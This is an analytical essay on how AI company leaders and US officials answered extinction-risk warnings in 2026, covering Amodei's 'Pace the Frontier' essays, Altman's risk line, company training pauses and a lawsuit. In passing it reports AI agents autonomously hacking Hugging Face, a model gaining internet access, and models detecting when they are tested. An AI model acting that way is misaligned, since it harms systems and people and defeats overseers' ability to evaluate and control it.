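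Newport gives no figures for the claim about revenue. The claim is doubtful because companies want to sell agents that finish long tasks without help, and such agents need some of the skills he worries about. He doesn't believe that this kind of AI can become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence, but he argues that the developers are reckless given their own belief that it can.

Axios tried to explain why AI researchers and the public understand a 10% p(doom) differently. Researchers at AI companies can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while other people hear it as they would if Boeing said it about a plane. This explains how a researcher can say the number calmly, but it isn't much of an excuse, because an engineer who was that uncertain whether a wing would hold wouldn't let passengers board.

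### Washington answers

The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Ted Cruz said on the talk show *The View* that Musk had once told him AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. He recalled reacting with "Holy crap", according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). TMZ dates Cruz's conversation with Musk to January, but it took place in March 2025. Cruz also called Coxon's claims "highly disturbing".

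Other members of Congress were alarmed too. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Trump, by contrast, said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A few days later he attacked the executives who were asking for restrictions, and *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a sick conspiracy".

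Vice President JD Vance said Americans "should not be scared" and called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. Two weeks later he dismissed the idea that AI could become like Skynet, the system that launches a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. He warned in the same remarks that the most powerful models already pose serious cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

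Vance's "Trojan horse" claim is about the companies' motives. They might well want rules that protect them from competition, but the danger could still be real. He comes closer to an argument when he distinguishes hacking from Skynet, but the Hugging Face incident makes that distinction less clear because the hackers were AI agents acting on their own.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a reason not to pause that doesn't depend on the danger being small. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Bessent probably wasn't thinking about extinction, but taken literally, his remark ranks losing to China as worse than extinction, the reverse of what Compton reportedly thought about the Nazis.

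The companies and the government were now each placing responsibility on the other. OpenAI had said in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, officials answered that there was little to fear, or that slowing down was impossible. On September 29 the companies signed voluntary standards at the White House. A developer can truthfully say that it asked for a public decision, but not that officials who dismissed the danger had considered the risk and accepted it for everyone.

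### Musk's reply: we all die anyway

At the same summit, someone raised the fear that AI could destroy humanity. Musk answered that he didn't want to disappoint anyone, but we are all going to die one day anyway. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* and Haberler's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026) both present the line as a joke. They give it in Turkish, so his English wording may have differed slightly. Haberler reports that he also said it would be bad if AI seized control of military systems and, for example, ordered a nuclear launch.

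Bostrom starts from the same fact, that everybody now alive will die, but he treats it as a reason to take risks with AI because superintelligence might cure mortality. Without that possible cure, mortality doesn't justify the risk, since it would justify a nuclear war just as well. An argument from mortality alone also leaves out the difference between eight billion people dying at different times, with others to follow them, and all of them dying at once.

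As a joke, it fits the resigned tone of "enjoy the ride" and of Musk's 2025 remark that he would at least like to be alive to see what happens. In 2024 he said the gamble was favorable, but he doesn't say that in any of these remarks. He seems to have moved from defending the gamble to finding ways to live with it.

### Altman draws a line at catastrophe

Altman gave Fortune an hour-long interview three days after Coxon's resignation. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he considers no gamble with humanity acceptable. He said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He also put off OpenAI's share sale until 2027, calling a sale "ill-timed" given the safety concerns.

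In an October interview, Politico asked Altman how OpenAI's views on regulation differed from Anthropic's. "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening," he said, in return for the benefits and for people having "agency". Headlines made this sound like a retreat from what he had said in September, but *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also includes his later qualification: "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand," but not "the really catastrophic risk".

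The bad things he had in mind were hacks, scams and other misuse. He would accept some of them rather than give up AI's benefits, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. This is an ordinary expected-value argument, and societies reason the same way about cars. For catastrophe, he sets a limit instead of weighing expected value. His two interviews are therefore compatible, and they commit him to a stricter position than Musk's claim that the good outcome outweighs the bad one.

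Altman also rejected some people's view that AI is so dangerous that a single company should hold it and share out the gains. He called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced systems.

Altman's line is hard to apply because the same product carries both kinds of risk. A company can't release the part of a model that helps scammers a little and hold back the part that might escape control, so it can accept the bounded risks only if it knows that the catastrophic one is absent or tiny.

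"Absent" is too much to ask. Altman said in July that the chance of extinction was very low, but a very low chance is still a gamble with humanity. He must therefore have some limit above zero below which he no longer counts it as a gamble. He hasn't said what that limit is, whereas Aaronson, who worked for him, at least named 2%.

Suppose the limit were 1 in 10,000. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations in which the system might do harm. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested, as "a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well because it detects a test, passing more tests provides no evidence of how it behaves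 elsewhere.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a "genuine loss of control event" was entirely possible if people did not act. Neither man described a bounded risk, but both were mostly looking ahead, so their statements don't show that the models OpenAI sells today are over Altman's line. Still, a company that follows Altman's rule will have to stop once it can no longer tell which side of the line a new model is on, without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous.

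### Amodei's two essays

Amodei responded to the same pressure by publishing a plan the weekend after Coxon's resignation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gives two reasons for his change of mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that a more capable swarm of agents, behaving as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could have done catastrophic damage.

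Amodei worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but it would not be extinction, and it is far from what Hubinger had described that week. Amodei expected the scale of the damage to keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

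His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments because some kinds of agreement are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He explained that "pacing" does not mean halting training or progress.

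Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to learn from. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Bostrom similarly advised building quickly and then pausing before full deployment.

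If Amodei is right that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk, even people who care only about those now alive should want it. About 170,000 people die each day, so around 1.5% of humanity would die during a two-year delay. Suppose superintelligence would either save everyone still alive or kill them all. Counting only lives saved, waiting two years is then worthwhile if it cuts a 25% risk of extinction to below about 24%.

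Altman backed the call for a slowdown the same day and promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", then explained that he agreed about the danger but not with every part of the plan. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that safety was an engineering problem and that the industry should focus on building AI safely rather than slowing down.

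This agreement weakens the counterfactual argument. For years each company had said it couldn't slow down because the others wouldn't. Once the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both said publicly that they wanted to slow down together, neither could cite the other as the reason for going at full speed. They could still cite Google, Meta and China, and the lack of any way to enforce a promise.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting Amodei direct it. He noted that Anthropic was then winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters, and was boasting to investors about a $30 trillion market. The leader of a race has the most to gain from asking everyone to hold their positions. But a slowdown would also reduce the risk if it worked, so Karpf's objection is a good reason to let someone else make the decision,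 but not to reject the slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) comes closest to saying whether he accepts the risk. He writes that people used to ask whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if building it were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks this view is fundamentally wrong because people's choices determine how large the risks are, and he writes that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

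He is right that the probability isn't fixed, as Christiano's estimates in 2023 also implied. But some risk remains after a company has done all it can to reduce it, and the company still has to decide whether the benefits justify that risk.

His optimism about good choices also seems to conflict with the 25% risk he gave in 2025, but the two are consistent if he expects many of the choices to be bad. If, hypothetically, the risk were 2% when people choose well and 40% when they don't, an overall risk of 25% would imply only about a 39% chance that they choose well. If he believes something like this, the essay describes the outcome he hopes for, while the 25% also accounts for the chance that people choose badly.

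In the essay, Amodei also restates the case for Anthropic's existence. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and so induces others to copy them. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He admits that being ahead both strengthens this influence and speeds up the whole field.

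In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the hiring example but complains that Amodei asserts his main claim without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that skill and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he thinks pulling others up to it while also pulling them toward superintelligence is a bad trade. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

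Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment goes beyond the counterfactual argument, under which a careful company should continue as long as it is safer than its rivals. But the condition is hard to meet. Anthropic could believe that safe superintelligence is possible, that nobody knows how to build it, and that the chance of disaster is 25%, and still have no reason to stop under this rule.

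The promise also has no mechanism for carrying it out. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its written commitment to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* recounts.

### What the companies actually paused

Both companies did stop some work in the second half of the year.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
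|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, after the attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Around September 1 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, after two incidents | Several weeks |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short in alignment tests | Shelved; it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one gained limited internet access | September 20 to October 1 |
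| November 30 | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's first pause in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The dates of OpenAI's autumn pause come from its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reuters covered the canceled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

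These pauses cost money, and they are better evidence than any interview that the companies will sometimes hold back. But most followed an accident, and they were short. Ten days after announcing its August pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which it released the following week. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of OpenAI following Altman's rule, because its tests found a problem before the public had the model.

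Anthropic's six-week delay is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei said he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard by improving its alignment work and its security against model theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

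In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, tried to estimate the effect of a delay like this. In their model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The small effect is plausible because Anthropic's rivals do not wait and its own smaller experiments continue.

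Anthropic could take this as support for what it has said all along. When it called for the option of a global pause in June, it argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If six weeks of waiting gives the world three days, acting alone has little effect. The benefit of the delay would have to come from what the 100 employees discover or from other companies following the example.

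The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will give up some time for safety, but it doesn't prove the company's sincerity, because a company worth around $2 trillion can absorb a delay of that length. In June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". The delay proves him wrong about full speed, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic would accept a slowdown long enough to lose its lead.

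Support for binding laws would be a better sign, as it was in 2024. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In August it backed a California law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report any loss of control, and it asked the state to go further. But Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, accused it of working to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In his second essay, Amodei asks for mandatory testing, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and the power to block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than Congress does. If Congress made his proposed safety rules law, Anthropic would have to obey them whatever its shareholders wanted.

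### The leaders' words in court

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

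A company whose chief executive has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" can hardly claim that nobody there had thought of the danger. Such warnings are much weaker evidence that the danger exists, since the people who gave the odds describe them as rough impressions. The companies can also answer that a responsible business owes the public a warning.

A victory for the nonprofits could leave the public knowing less about what developers expect. If courts treat an honest estimate as an admission, executives will stop giving estimates, and Altman's "very low" in July will become the standard answer. But an ordinary lawsuit for damages comes after the harm, and nobody could bring one after an extinction, so anyone who wants courts to deal with this risk has to ask them to act beforehand.

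Amodei's second essay partly answers the case, though he may not have had it in mind. He writes that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey a safety law. He thus accepts responsibility for accidents but not a court order to stop, and he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signers complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker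 and Max Tegmark among the signers. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction.

The list included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who can't all have meant the same thing. An accelerationist may want to expose what he considers hypocrisy about a danger he doesn't believe in. A safety researcher may think that no company is safe, and that Anthropic most needs to hear it because it advertises its caution. The phrase also leaves open whether Anthropic is safer than its competitors. Someone can think a company does more good than harm and still think it runs a risk that no company should, as Carlsmith does.

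Twelve days later, Amodei offered Anthropic's record as his defense. He conceded "many mistakes" but wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concluded that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. At the start of December the lawsuit was three weeks old, and Anthropic still planned to begin training its next model in January.
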